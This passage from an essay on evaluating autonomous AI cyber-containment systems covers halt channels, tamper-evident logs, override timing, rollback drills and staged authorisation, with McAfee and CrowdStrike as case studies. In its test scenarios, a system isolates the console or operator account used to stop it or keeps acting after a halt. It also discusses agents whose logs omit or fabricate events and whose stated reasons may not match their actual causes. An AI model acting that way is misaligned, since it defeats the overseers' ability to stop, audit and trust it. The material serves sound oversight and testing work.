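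However, these links recover quickly, whereas a firewall failure may separate two agents for an hour, during which each builds a different record of events.

### When contact returns

Reconnection can cause wrong containments even if the system worked correctly while offline. An order sent before the link failed may arrive after an analyst has dismissed the alert, as can happen when Defender keeps retrying an isolation command on a switched-off workstation.

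Each command should carry an expiry time and a number that identifies the decision behind it. The enforcement point should reject a command that has expired or that a later decision has replaced. It needs both checks because clocks can be wrong. Testers should deliver commands late, out of order, and with the sender's and enforcement point's clocks ten minutes apart.

*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026), an audit of CAGE Challenge 4, found that silently dropping commands is not a good solution. The challenge's simulator discards any command sent to an agent that is still carrying out another, and reports no error. It also deducts one point from the team's score for each command to restore a machine, whether the command runs or is discarded.

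Rice and colleagues added a scripted supervisor that could send commands to two leading defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, which normally lose about 191 and 131 points an episode. Holding the supervisor's commands until the agent was free improved the scores by 25.3 points for KEEP and 27.6 for H-MARL Expert. Avoiding the penalty accounted for 11.9 and 20.6 points of those gains, and the remaining 13.4 and 7.0 came from what happened on the network. Against an attacker that focused on disruption, the gains rose to 172.7 and 316.3 points, and avoiding the penalty accounted for only a small part.

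In this simulator, the defenders' longest action takes five steps, so a held command is still fairly recent when it runs. The result therefore doesn't justify running an hour-old command after an outage, but it does show why the sender needs confirmation of whether a command ran, expired or is still waiting. Testers should count actions on the target machines, because a count of commands sent would include those that were lost.

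The system needs a rule for resolving conflicting decisions that doesn't depend on which message arrives last. If a technician on site releases a server while the server is out of contact, an older order from the central system shouldn't isolate it again. New evidence might justify doing so, but the system should tell the technician and, for an important server, ask first.

Two agents may also have blocked the same address for different reasons while out of contact. If one block was a false alarm and the other was correct, lifting the first must leave the second in force. The analyst should see both reasons together, or the remaining block will look like a mistake. Testers can create two such blocks, reconnect the agents and lift the blocks in either order.

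The backlog of records that arrives when contact returns can also trigger containment by mistake. If a clerk saves ten documents a minute during a 40-minute interruption, 400 records may arrive in the first minute after it ends. A rule that looks for 400 changed documents in a minute could wrongly flag them as ransomware if it uses arrival times instead of save times. Testers should disconnect the sensors for an hour of ordinary work, then reconnect them and check that the system takes no containment action.

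### Halting it through two channels

People must be able to stop the system even when it is causing the problem. Lohn and colleagues list the ability to redirect or terminate the system among the requirements for a trustworthy autonomous defence. A single off switch is not enough, because the system might isolate the console that holds it or disable the operator's account.

A second channel helps most when it doesn't depend on the same things as the first. If two channels fail independently, each 5% of the time, both will be down at once 0.25% of the time. If both need a login server that is down 2% of the time, both will be down at least 2% of the time. During the Facebook outage, staff reportedly couldn't log in to internal tools, and engineers couldn't get into the data centres to make repairs. Organisations should therefore check both who knows the password and who can open the server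 room when the network is down.

The first channel might be a button on the operators' console. The second could be a separate management network, with its own login, that reaches the enforcing program directly. Both should make that program refuse new requests and cancel waiting ones. Sending the model a stop command isn't enough, since a crashed or deceived model might not follow it. Microsoft requires a support case before it turns off attack disruption altogether, which is too slow for either channel, so Defender's customers should test how quickly a change to their automation settings takes effect.

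A halt test should run while the system is busy:

1. Testers start a simulated attack, wait until several containment commands are queued, and halt the system from the console. They record when the last action takes effect on a target machine.
2. They restart the system and make it isolate the console. In separate runs, they make it disable the operator's account and cut off the login server.
3. They confirm that the first channel no longer works, then halt the system through the second, using only the staff and credentials available at night.
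4. They cut the second channel and check that the first still works.
5. They cut both, and check that the system's authority to act ends at its time limit.

In every run, each machine's existing blocks should end up in the safe state chosen for that machine. Releasing every block would free the attacker, but leaving the login server isolated could prevent staff from repairing anything else. Testers should also restart the halted system's computer to check that software that starts automatically doesn't resume containment without authorisation.

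## Can people see what it did, step in and recover?

Halting the system does not reverse what it has already done. Someone still has to work out which machines it cut off and why, and then get them working again. That is much harder without a reliable record of each decision.

### What one decision should leave behind

Suppose, as before, that the system wrongly isolates the payroll server at 15:00. A reviewer needs eight kinds of record to find out what went wrong. The details in this example are invented.

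| Record | Example | What a reviewer can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence seen | 4,000 files renamed in six minutes, no backup copies deleted | Whether the system had grounds to act |
| Asset and change context | Labelled "application server"; change calendar last updated at 09:00 | Whether the fault lay in the data or the judgement |
| Versions | Detection model 8.2, policy 31, prompt 14 | Which system to rerun |
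| Options considered | Ask an analyst, block one port, isolate | Whether it overlooked a narrower action |
| Command sent | Isolate PAY-02, no time limit | Whether the command matched the decision |
| Confirmation received | Acknowledged and traffic stopped at 15:00:05 | When the outage began |
| Override | An analyst released the server at 15:20, citing a migration | Who stepped in, and why |
| Restoration | Payroll program restarted at 16:10, test payment succeeded | The time to restore |

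Kang and colleagues give a similar list and add confidence scores and the state of software updates. They measure completeness as the share of required items available when an incident happens, with a default pass mark of 95%. A log missing one of 20 required items could therefore pass, but if the missing item is the change calendar, nobody can settle whether the system should have known about the migration. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, uses a better rule. If a record needed to judge an action is missing, the verdict on that action is "undecidable", whatever else the log contains.

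A containment log that records only "isolate", without the command's details, would be nearly useless. Zhao points out that a draft internet standard for authorising agents requires logs to include the action requested, but not details such as an email's recipient. The EU's AI Act won't fill this gap soon. It will require high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 at the earliest, but it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular question, and a containment system may not count as high-risk.

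People also need to be able to match records from different machines. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, written with agencies in eight other countries, recommends that every system record times in Coordinated Universal Time, ideally to the millisecond, and that each event have a unique identifier. If the change calendar used local time and the containment log did not, a migration that began before the isolation could seem to have begun after it. The guidance also warns that default retention periods are often too short, because an organisation can take up to 18 months to discover an incident.

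A reviewer should also check who wrote each record. Zhao gives a hypothetical example in which an agent's log records that a user confirmed an outgoing email in a chat window, but the server that issues approvals has no approval for it. Likewise, if the containment system's log records that an analyst approved an action, the program that enforces actions should hold an earlier approval for the same action on the same machine.

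### Catching changes to the log

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and almost any change to the data produces a different one. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, calculates each hash from the entry's sequence number, its contents and the previous hash. The hashes below are invented and have two characters, while real ones of this type have 64.

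| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15:00, system isolates PAY-02 | 00 | 4f |
| 2 | 15:20, analyst releases PAY-02 | 4f | b2 |
| 3 | 16:10, technician restarts payroll program | b2 | 9d |

Suppose someone changes 15:20 to 15:05 in the second entry to hide a slow response. The entry now produces the hash 71, which doesn't match the b2 stored beside it. If the forger replaces b2 with 71, the third entry still lists b2 as the previous hash, so the mismatch moves there. But a forger who can rewrite the whole log can also update the third entry, which gives it a new hash, c8. The chain is then consistent again, and only someone who saved 9d elsewhere can detect the change.

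Deleting the third entry is even easier, because the first two form a valid chain without it. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes such a log for a biosecurity screening system. To catch such deletions, it allows the log to be checked against the latest hash and the number of entries, both stored elsewhere.

Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents forgery by anyone who doesn't have the key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports 500 attempts to edit, delete, reorder or forge entries in a keyed chain of ten, all of which the check detected. This mostly confirms that the code works, since the mathematics already rules out such forgeries without the key. None of the attempts removed entries from the end of the chain.

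The containment system must have neither the key nor permission to change old entries, or an attacker who took it over could alter the record of the attack. For high-impact systems, Kang and colleagues recommend a one-way channel, such as a data diode, hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises keeping logs on a separate network and letting only staff with a justified need alter them. Containment software often has broad administrator rights, so testers should use its own credentials to try to edit, delete and shorten the log.

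Even a perfect chain can't reveal an action the system never recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *Hearsay* (2026) proposes keeping a second log outside the agent's software and comparing the two in both directions. Events found only in the outside log were omitted from the agent's record, and events found only in the agent's record were fabricated or rewritten.

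The EDR server and the firewalls keep their own lists of commands, which testers can compare with the containment system's log. To test this comparison, they can carry out one containment with its log entry suppressed, add an entry for another that never happened, and check that the comparison finds both.

### Why an explanation is not a cause

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log an agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected. These records are useful, but they don't prove why a language model acted. The model generates its explanation the same way it generates its other output, and the explanation can be plausible without matching what produced the action. A log can prove that the model wrote "I isolated the server because its backups were being deleted", but not that the sentence is true. In *Hearsay*, most of what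 examiners cited from the outside log was the agent's own words.

Testers can check the model's stated reason for a decision by removing the evidence for that reason and running the decision again. Suppose the model isolates the server in 20 of 20 reruns with the original evidence, and in 19 of 20 after testers remove the record of deleted backups. That record was probably not necessary for the decision. It might still have been sufficient, if the record of renamed files was also sufficient, so testers should remove both records in a further set of runs.

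This test needs the exact inputs and the same model version, which the vendor may have withdrawn. It also gives only probabilities. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that even a complete set of inputs can't guarantee a unique explanation. A fixed playbook is much easier to investigate, because its rules show which condition triggered the action.

### Records that containment destroys

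Containment can cut off or destroy the evidence needed to judge it. An isolated workstation can still reach its EDR management server, but it may lose contact with the separate server that collects its Windows logs. Switching off a machine erases its memory, which may hold the only trace of the malware. Disabling a service account that collects logs could stop log collection from hundreds of machines.

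Isolated machines may keep recording locally, but many systems overwrite their oldest logs when storage runs out. If a server has room for 50 MB of logs and writes 10 MB an hour, after eight hours of isolation it will have overwritten the logs from the first three. Those logs would show what the suspected malware did once it lost its connection.

Numbering the events from each source shows when one is missing. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating incidents that involve AI agents, raises live alarms when it finds such gaps. But a gap shows only when a later event arrives, and a machine that has been switched off sends no more events. Each source should therefore also send a regular signal, with an alarm that goes off if the signal stops.

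Testers can check for lost records by running a script that writes one numbered event a second on the target machine. In separate runs, they isolate the machine, switch it off, block its traffic and disable the account that collects its logs. After restoring it, they sort the events by whether they arrived on time, late or never. At least one isolation should last long enough to fill the local storage. If records disappear, the organisation can enlarge that storage or let isolated machines keep a one-way route to the log server.

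### The chance of stepping in

A product can have an override button that nobody could press in time. Kang and colleagues therefore treat human intervention as a probability:

*P*ᵢₙₜ = Pr(a qualified person overrides the action within *τ*)

where *τ* is the time available. The probability depends on the system's control state and on the moment, since an analyst at noon may respond faster than one at three in the morning.

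Suppose the system wrongly isolates the payment server from the earlier examples, which loses $3,000 for each minute offline.

| Time after the decision | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | The isolation takes effect |
| 6 minutes | An analyst acknowledges the alert |
| 10 minutes | The analyst concludes that the isolation was wrong |
| 11 minutes | The release takes effect |

To prevent the isolation, the analyst would have to understand and cancel it within five seconds, so *P*ᵢₙₜ is practically zero, and it would be wrong to describe this arrangement as human approval. But the analyst can limit how long the isolation lasts. Eleven minutes offline costs about $33,000, compared with $540,000 if nobody looked for three hours.

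The system could instead wait ten minutes so the analyst could object. Ransomware that rewrites 400 documents a minute would damage another 4,000 in that time. If neither the delay nor the outage is acceptable, the organisation must decide beforehand whether the action belongs inside the boundary. Yazdinejad and colleagues call this mismatch a "governance latency gap" and argue that accountability has to move to the people who design the system and set its limits.

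For a longer deadline, the chance of reversing a mistake in time depends on several steps. Suppose the organisation wants mistakes reversed by a person within 15 minutes. The alert reaches the analyst 98% of the time. The analyst responds soon enough in 90% of those cases, and recognises the mistake in time in 80% of those. The release then works 95% of the time. The chance of meeting the deadline is 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 67%. A dashboard that measures only acknowledgements would show 88%.

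Kang and colleagues would estimate *P*ᵢₙₜ from acknowledgement logs, the availability of override channels and on-call records. None of these shows whether the analyst understood the action. Ordinary operation may not provide enough evidence either, since a correct containment needs no override. Testers therefore have to plant wrong containments on test machines, without warning and on every shift. They should also include correct ones, because otherwise an analyst who released every machine would get a perfect score.

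If analysts reverse 14 of 20 planted mistakes in time, the estimated success rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of 46% to 88%. The average may also hide a large difference between shifts, such as ten out of ten by day and four out of ten at night. Kang and colleagues set the pass mark at 95% of overrides arriving within the limit. Testers should count mistakes that nobody reversed as failures, since leaving them out would make analysts look faster than they are.

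People also need to be able to contain a machine themselves. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the current revision of SP 800-61, suggests automating some containment but recommends that staff also be able to choose and carry out actions manually.

### When McAfee's antivirus disabled its own customers

On 21 April 2010, the security company McAfee sent business customers an antivirus update that identified svchost.exe, a standard Windows file, as a virus. The software acted on the file automatically, and the affected Windows XP computers restarted repeatedly and lost their network connections.

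About a third of Rhode Island's hospitals stopped treating emergency patients without traumas, according to CBS News' *Anti-Virus Program Causes PC Reboot Mayhem*. The McAfee update also took down about 8,000 of the 25,000 computers at the University of Michigan's health system and medical school (Reed, 2010, *Software update shuts down thousands of University of Michigan Health System*). Staff there stopped the update remotely before it reached more machines, and some areas switched to paper. McAfee initially estimated that the fault had affected less than 0.5% of its customers' accounts worldwide, so a global error rate is a poor measure of the harm to one organisation.

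Bruneau (2010), in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, explains that administrators used McAfee's management software to distribute updates across a network, but could not use it to undo this one because the affected machines had lost their network connection. Many technicians had to carry the repair from computer to computer. One administrator repaired some machines remotely with a startup script, but this worked only where the antivirus software had not removed the file.

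McAfee issued a patch that stopped the false detection but did not restore the missing file, which had to be repaired separately, according to the company's instructions reproduced in ABC11's *McAfee issues manual fix* (2010). McAfee also warned users who had seen the false alert not to restart before the repair, though many people restart a computer when it misbehaves. McAfee's support site was slow and at times unavailable, and criminals set up websites offering fake fixes. Late the next day, the company estimated that most affected systems were working again, according to AFP's report *McAfee* (2010).

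McAfee blamed a recent change to its test environment. *Follow-up* (Jason, 2010), an affected administrator's account of a McAfee engineer's talk, adds that the change suited one government customer and hid the problem on the common version of Windows XP. The company also had no quick way to withdraw a bad update. One remedy discussed at the talk was for customers to test each update on a varied sample of their own machines first. A containment system's detection rules need the same testing, even though it delays protection against new attacks.

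### Recovering from hundreds of isolations

An organisation can rehearse such a failure on a cyber range. In the exercise, a faulty rule and a wrongly set cap might lead the system to isolate 400 machines, including the domain controllers and DNS servers. Testers could also leave a simulated attacker on two of them, so that releasing all 400 at once would be a mistake.

1. **Stop new actions.** Staff halt the system, cancel its queued commands and check on the network that the number of isolated machines has stopped rising. They leave existing isolations in place for now.
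2. **Regain administrator access.** They use an emergency account, from a machine that the system cannot isolate. They also need phone numbers on paper, because email and chat may depend on the login servers that are down.
3. **Preserve evidence.** They copy the logs, the faulty rule and the list of isolations to separate storage, and start a record of their own actions. Copying all 400 disks would delay recovery, so they copy the disks and memory of a few machines, including any with independent signs of attack.
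4. **Restore shared services.** They check the domain controllers, DNS servers and management servers for signs of compromise and bring them back first.
5. **Release the rest in groups.** They start with five machines of different kinds, then release 20, then 100, and pause after each group to check that the machines work and stay connected. Machines flagged only by the faulty rule go first. Those with a second sign of attack wait for an analyst.
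6. **Confirm the recovery.** The people who own each service check that it works, and staff keep monitoring it.

NIST recommends checking that essential services return in the right order, but leaves the organisation to decide that order. It also advises having a procedure for rebuilding the main login system. The fourth step can stall if the services depend on one another. Staff may need a domain login to open the management console, Windows computers find domain controllers through DNS, and the DNS servers may stay isolated until someone releases them from the console. The exercise should start with all three unavailable to show whether the emergency account works without them.

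Testers should record how long each step takes, when half and then 95% of the machines are working again, and whether staff release either attacker. They should also run the exercise with remote release disabled, as it effectively was for many of McAfee's customers. If each machine takes 15 minutes to repair by hand, four technicians working continuously need 25 hours to repair 400 machines. If remote release works for all but 20, they need 75 minutes to repair the rest.

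## What results should allow it to be switched on?

A system can pass every halt drill and release workstations within minutes, yet take an hour and a half to release a payment server. An organisation with those results should decide separately whether to allow each action on each class of asset, rather than approve or reject the whole product, because good results on workstations don't make the servers safer.

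### What an average score hides

In the earlier example, a system with 99% precision over 1,000 isolations was wrong about 10 of the 20 servers it isolated. Another 1,000 correct workstation isolations would raise its precision to 99.5%, but it would still have been wrong about half the servers.

Some failures should be judged on their own rather than averaged with other results. If the system keeps isolating machines after staff have halted it, even once, high precision doesn't make up for that. Staff have to find the cause, fix it and repeat the test.

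Scores from research simulators are no better as pass marks. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) found that agents' average rewards correlated poorly with a separate ground-truth score. Hicks and colleagues note that an average reward shows only how well an agent has optimised that reward, and want evaluators to examine which machines are attacked and how often. Scores also vary by chance. Rice and colleagues ran one trained defender, KEEP, several times on the same 100 episodes of CAGE Challenge 4. Its average score varied by up to 14.9 points because KEEP chooses its actions partly at random. Only 4.65 points separated first and second place in the competition. If the pass mark were near its usual score, KEEP would pass on some runs and fail on others.

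### SecODD's checks and conditions

Kang and colleagues propose four measurable checks.

| Check | What testers measure | Default for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence completeness | Share of the required records available when an incident happens | At least 95% |
| Override delay | Time a qualified person takes to override an action | 95% of overrides within the time limit, and two approvals for the highest-impact actions |
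| Rollback | Share of rollbacks that succeed, and how long they take | A rehearsed rollback or fallback that finishes within its time limit |
| Safe halt | Whether an operator can stop the system and reduce its authority | Works through at least two independent channels |

SecODD measures rollback time from when staff begin the rollback. In the earlier example, the payment server was down for 50 minutes, but 24 of them passed before anyone decided to release it, so SecODD would record 26 minutes. An organisation should set its limit on the whole outage instead.

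Kang and colleagues also set seven conditions, which they call a Mitigation Safe Harbor. They use the name to mean evidence that an organisation took due care, not legal immunity.

1. The organisation has declared a versioned action boundary and a list of forbidden actions.
2. People authorise high-impact actions beforehand and review them within a set time.
3. An independent evaluation has produced evidence from simulated attacks and shadow mode.
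4. Tamper-evident logs record what the system saw, which versions it ran and what it did.
5. Safety-critical updates go in by the vendor's deadline.
6. Staff rehearse overrides and rollbacks on a published schedule, using more than one channel for overrides.
7. The organisation reports incidents to the responsible registry, with deadlines at 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

High-impact actions, such as revoking credentials, need to meet all seven requirements. For reversible actions, Kang and colleagues require a risk assessment and controls on overrides, logging, rollback and updates, but not an independent evaluation.

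The thresholds are proposed defaults that each operator can change. Nobody has validated them in the field. Kang and colleagues applied them only to their two invented scenarios and say the numbers need calibrating against shadow-mode records and override drills from real security teams.

More seriously, none of the four checks limits how often the system is wrong. A system that isolated twenty healthy workstations a day could pass all four if it logged each isolation and staff reversed it promptly. The third condition requires shadow-mode evidence but doesn't specify what that evidence has to show. An organisation that uses SecODD should therefore add its own limit on false containments and require shadow mode for reversible actions too.

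### Three grounds for granting authority

An organisation can speed up its response by approving a playbook in advance. In pilots with critical infrastructure companies, automation cut response times from 11 hours to 10 minutes, and some pre-approved responses took one second, according to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. But approving a response doesn't show how often the alert that triggers it will misfire on the organisation's own network.

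The vendor's testing is another ground for switching containment on. Microsoft, for example, states 99% precision for Defender's containment actions. A vendor sees far more attacks than any single customer does, so its data on rare attacks is the best available. But an average over all customers may not hold for a company with unusual software.

Morley (2026) argues in *On Earned Autonomy* that neither ground is enough for attacks that match no known category, and that a system should earn its authority on the network it will defend. It would first run in shadow mode, and people would review a varied sample of its decisions. If it met a threshold set in advance, it could act on one class of abuse, such as credential stuffing, but success there would not give it authority over anything else. Testing would then continue, and the system would be suspended automatically if its performance fell.

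Organisations are right to ask for local evidence, because only local evidence includes their own backups and migrations. But Morley's examples show how easily people can misread it. In one hypothetical example, a system has a false-positive rate of 0.02% over 30 days and 847,000 events. If nearly all of those events were benign, the system would have wrongly blocked about 169 of them, or five to six a day.

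In another hypothetical example, the system faces Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that let attackers read servers' memory, before anyone knew about it. In shadow mode the system had flagged 23 cases of unusual encrypted traffic, of which 19 were malicious (83%, with a 95% interval of 61% to 95%). The operator's threshold is 90%, yet the system may act because its stated confidence in the new case is 91.3%. That confidence is the model's own estimate, which the shadow-mode results were meant to check. The 23 earlier cases were also different kinds of traffic, so they are only indirect evidence about a new attack.

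Morley founded NullRabbit, which builds such a system, and the published record of *On Earned Autonomy* (2026) lists its software as a concept. He acknowledges the conflict of interest and wants different people to build the system, operate it and grant its authority. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that an agent must not be able to qualify its own evidence or approve its own promotion.

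I would use all three. Playbooks can limit what the system does, the vendor's data can cover attacks too rare to appear locally, and shadow mode can measure false containments.

### The cost of waiting

Long trials leave defenders slow while attackers get faster. On 3 December 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reported new guidance from the US agency on the subject. Morley argues that if a system's record shows it would have been right repeatedly, a person who holds up its actions provides delay rather than oversight. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem: good rules for these systems depend on operational experience, which nobody gains without deploying them.

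Shadow mode can provide some of the evidence needed to switch the system on, without giving it any authority. But during the trial, the system can't stop real attacks, and an organisation can estimate the loss. Suppose ransomware reaches a workstation once every two years and prompt isolation would save $40,000. A 60-day trial then costs about $3,300 on average in attacks that the system could have stopped. If ransomware arrives every month, the same trial costs about $80,000, and a shorter one may be better.

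The organisation can also switch on some actions before others. Frick (2021), in *Applying “Low-Regret” Methodology for Response to Indicators*, recommends first automating actions that are extremely unlikely to disrupt operations, even if the suspicion behind them is wrong. Suppose a threat feed lists an internet address as malicious. The software checks whether anyone in the organisation has ever contacted it. If nobody has, the software blocks it, because doing so interrupts no existing work. If the address is on a list of addresses the organisation uses, an analyst decides. Frick reports that in pilot work up to 99% of the listed items that weren't false positives had never been used by the organisation.

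*C* in the earlier rule is close to zero here, so even weak evidence justifies the block. Johns Hopkins APL's *New Cyber Defense Feed Protects Government Systems in Live Trial* reports that a four-state pilot of this approach cut response time from about three days to under three minutes. The laboratory ran the pilot itself, but the reduction is plausible because the software no longer waited for an analyst.

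Low-regret blocking doesn't help with a workstation that is already encrypting files, and isolating a workstation in use always interrupts somebody. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework without experiments of its own, would let software isolate a production machine without human approval only where automatic restoration has been tested. Otherwise, a person should approve each isolation. Blocks that expire automatically can be switched on earlier, so a sensible order is unused addresses, temporary blocks, workstations and then servers.

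### A decision sheet for isolating workstations

The sheet below covers tests on a company's 2,000 office workstations and, for comparison, the same tests on its application servers. All the numbers are illustrative. The costs come from the earlier examples, where a wrong isolation cost $400 on a workstation and $200,000 on a payment server.

| Measure | Workstation limit | Workstation result | Server limit | Server result |
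|---|---|---|---|---|
| False containments (95% upper bound) | 1 a week | 3 in 60 days of shadow mode, so up to 0.9 a week. **Pass** | 1 a year | 0 in 60 days, so up to 18 a year. **Not shown** |
| Time to restore | 180 minutes, in at least 95% of cases | 59 of 59 in time. **Pass** | 50 minutes, in at least 95% of cases | 17 of 20 in time. **Fail** |
| Boundary violations | None | None in 54 combinations. **Pass** | None | None in 54 combinations. **Pass** |
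| Failed halts | None | None in 20 drills. **Pass** | None | None in the same 20 drills. **Pass** |
| Simulated attacks contained in time | 24 of 30 | 27. **Pass** | 24 of 30 | 26. **Pass** |

The system may isolate workstations but not servers. A product-wide score would have shown eight passes out of ten and hidden the reason.

The last row is there because a system that never acted would pass the others. The company must set every limit before the tests, and a good result in one row can't make up for a bad one in another. A failed halt would count against both classes because the same two channels stop the system everywhere.

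At the limit of one a week, false containments of workstations would cost about $20,800 a year. Prompt isolation would cover that cost if it prevented one $40,000 attack roughly every two years. By the earlier calculation for trials without failures, 59 rollbacks that all finish on time are just enough to show that no more than 5% are late.

The servers had fewer false containments than the workstations but still didn't qualify. Even with no mistakes, the company would need three years of shadow mode to show a rate below one false containment a year. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise argues, about a different kind of agent, that some actions are too rare for a local record to justify wider autonomy, even if that record is spotless. For servers, the company would do better to test a narrower action, such as blocking one port, that does less harm when it is wrong.

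The decision to switch on autonomous containment should not rely on how often analysts approve the system's advice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a proposal to widen an agent's authority once people approve about 95% of its actions unchanged. But an analyst who approves everything, including mistakes, produces a 100% approval rate. If approvals and rollbacks are both rising, people are probably checking less carefully.

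The permission should be narrow enough to fit in one row of a table. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) recommends one row for each workflow, listing the level of autonomy, the person responsible and the date the permission expires. Here the row might allow the system to isolate up to ten office workstations at a time until 30 June, with the head of security operations responsible. Disabling the clerk's account would need its own row and tests.

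### Enabling it in stages

The company could start with 50 workstations, move to 500 and then to all 2,000. The early stages provide limited evidence about rare mistakes. At a rate of one false containment a week across 2,000 machines, a group of 50 would have one about every 40 weeks, so two weeks without one would be weak evidence that the system is safe to expand. A group of 500 would have about two in eight weeks, and seven in that time would be a strong sign that the real rate is too high.

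A small first group does catch a fault that hits nearly every machine. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released such a fault to its customers, crashing millions of Windows devices (The Hacker News, 2024). CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the fault got through the tests.

CrowdStrike's security software reads detection rules from content files sent out separately from the program. In February 2024 the company added a new type of rule with 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare them with. Nobody noticed, because the test rules and the first rules sent to customers had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value. One of the rules released on 19 July required a specific value in that field. The program tried to read a 21st value, ran past the end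 of the list and crashed Windows. The software that checked new rules before release had missed the problem because it was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

This was a faulty update, not a false containment, because the software hadn't classified any machine as under attack or triggered its isolation. But containment systems depend on the same kind of updates, and months of successful use had not tested a field that no rule had yet used.

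CrowdStrike has since added staged release for these files. Each new rule goes first to a small test group, known as a canary, and then to larger and larger groups of machines. After each step the company waits, collects data on the effects, and rolls the rule back if it finds crashes or a jump in false detections. Customers can also choose where and when they receive the updates.

Staging delays protection, which can conflict with SecODD's condition that safety-critical updates be installed by the vendor's deadline. A few hours on a varied group of test machines would have revealed a crash like this one. An organisation can usually delay even an urgent update that long, and can keep longer waits for changes that affect the system's containment decisions.

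### Withdrawing authority automatically

Permission should lapse automatically when the evidence behind it no longer holds. It should end immediately if the system crosses a boundary or fails to halt. Kang and colleagues would also suspend permission when a rollback rehearsal fails or takes too long, until a retest succeeds.

The company should set a limit on the number of false containments, because it has already accepted that some will happen. It might withdraw the system's authority over workstations after four in a week. If the true rate is one a week, the count will reach four by chance in about one week a year. If a bad update raises the rate to ten a week, the count will reach four in 99 weeks out of 100. Isolations that nobody has reviewed within a day should count as false, because otherwise the count would never reach the limit if the security team fell behind on reviews.

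Microsoft already does something similar with the AI agents that repair faults in its cloud network, which Malik (2026) describes in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*. If an agent fails too often on one category of incident, it automatically drops to a lower level of authority for that category. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can go back to giving advice. Malik reports that fewer than 5% of the agents' repairs were unnecessary and that none of the unnecessary repairs affected customers, but he doesn't give the thresholds or the number of incidents. The result is hard to apply to containment. The repair system checks for spare capacity before it takes a router out of service, but a clerk whose workstation is isolated usually has no other to use. A containment system also faces attackers who may try to trick it, and the repair agents don't.

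An attacker could exploit automatic withdrawal by provoking four false containments and then starting the real attack. The system should therefore call an analyst the moment it loses authority, and something simpler should take over. Vallabhaneni and colleagues describe a switch that returns their system to rule-based logging in under a minute, but logging doesn't contain anything. A fixed playbook that isolates a workstation only when a process deletes its backup copies would leave some protection in place overnight. A person should decide whether to restore full authority.

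### Retesting after a change

Test results apply to the system and network that produced them. The table lists the tests that different changes call for.

| Change | What may differ | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Any decision, including ones it used to get right | Shadow mode, benign activity and simulated attacks |
| New detection rule | Decisions on one kind of activity, or the stability of the software | A replay of an ordinary week, then a canary group |
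| New server or moved service | Asset labels and dependencies | Boundary tests, and rollback for that class of machine |
| New link to a firewall or login system | Whether commands and reversals arrive | Confirmation, rollback and halt tests |

Retraining is a particular reason to doubt earlier test results. Rice and colleagues trained three new copies of KEEP with the same corrected recipe, changing only the random starting point. The copies' average scores ranged from −317 to −190, compared with −191 for the released version. An organisation that tested the released version but deployed the worst copy would have a much weaker defender than the one it tested.

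The retest also has to limit both missed attacks and false containments. Vallabhaneni and colleagues require every model update to keep catching a minimum share of known attacks. That is a good rule, but an update could pass it by containing far more machines, including healthy ones.

Sixty days of shadow mode for every update would be impractical. Where the product allows it, the old version can keep acting while the new one runs in shadow mode on the same events. If both make the same decision in 9,960 of 10,000 suspicious cases, reviewers can concentrate on the other 40. This won't reveal mistakes that both versions make, but the original test already counted those.

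Customers of commercial products often can't do this. Microsoft updates its detection models continuously rather than in single releases, so a customer may never learn which change altered a decision. Customers can still run the same few benign scripts and simulated attacks on spare machines every morning, and withdraw the system's authority over that class of machine if it starts isolating the wrong ones.
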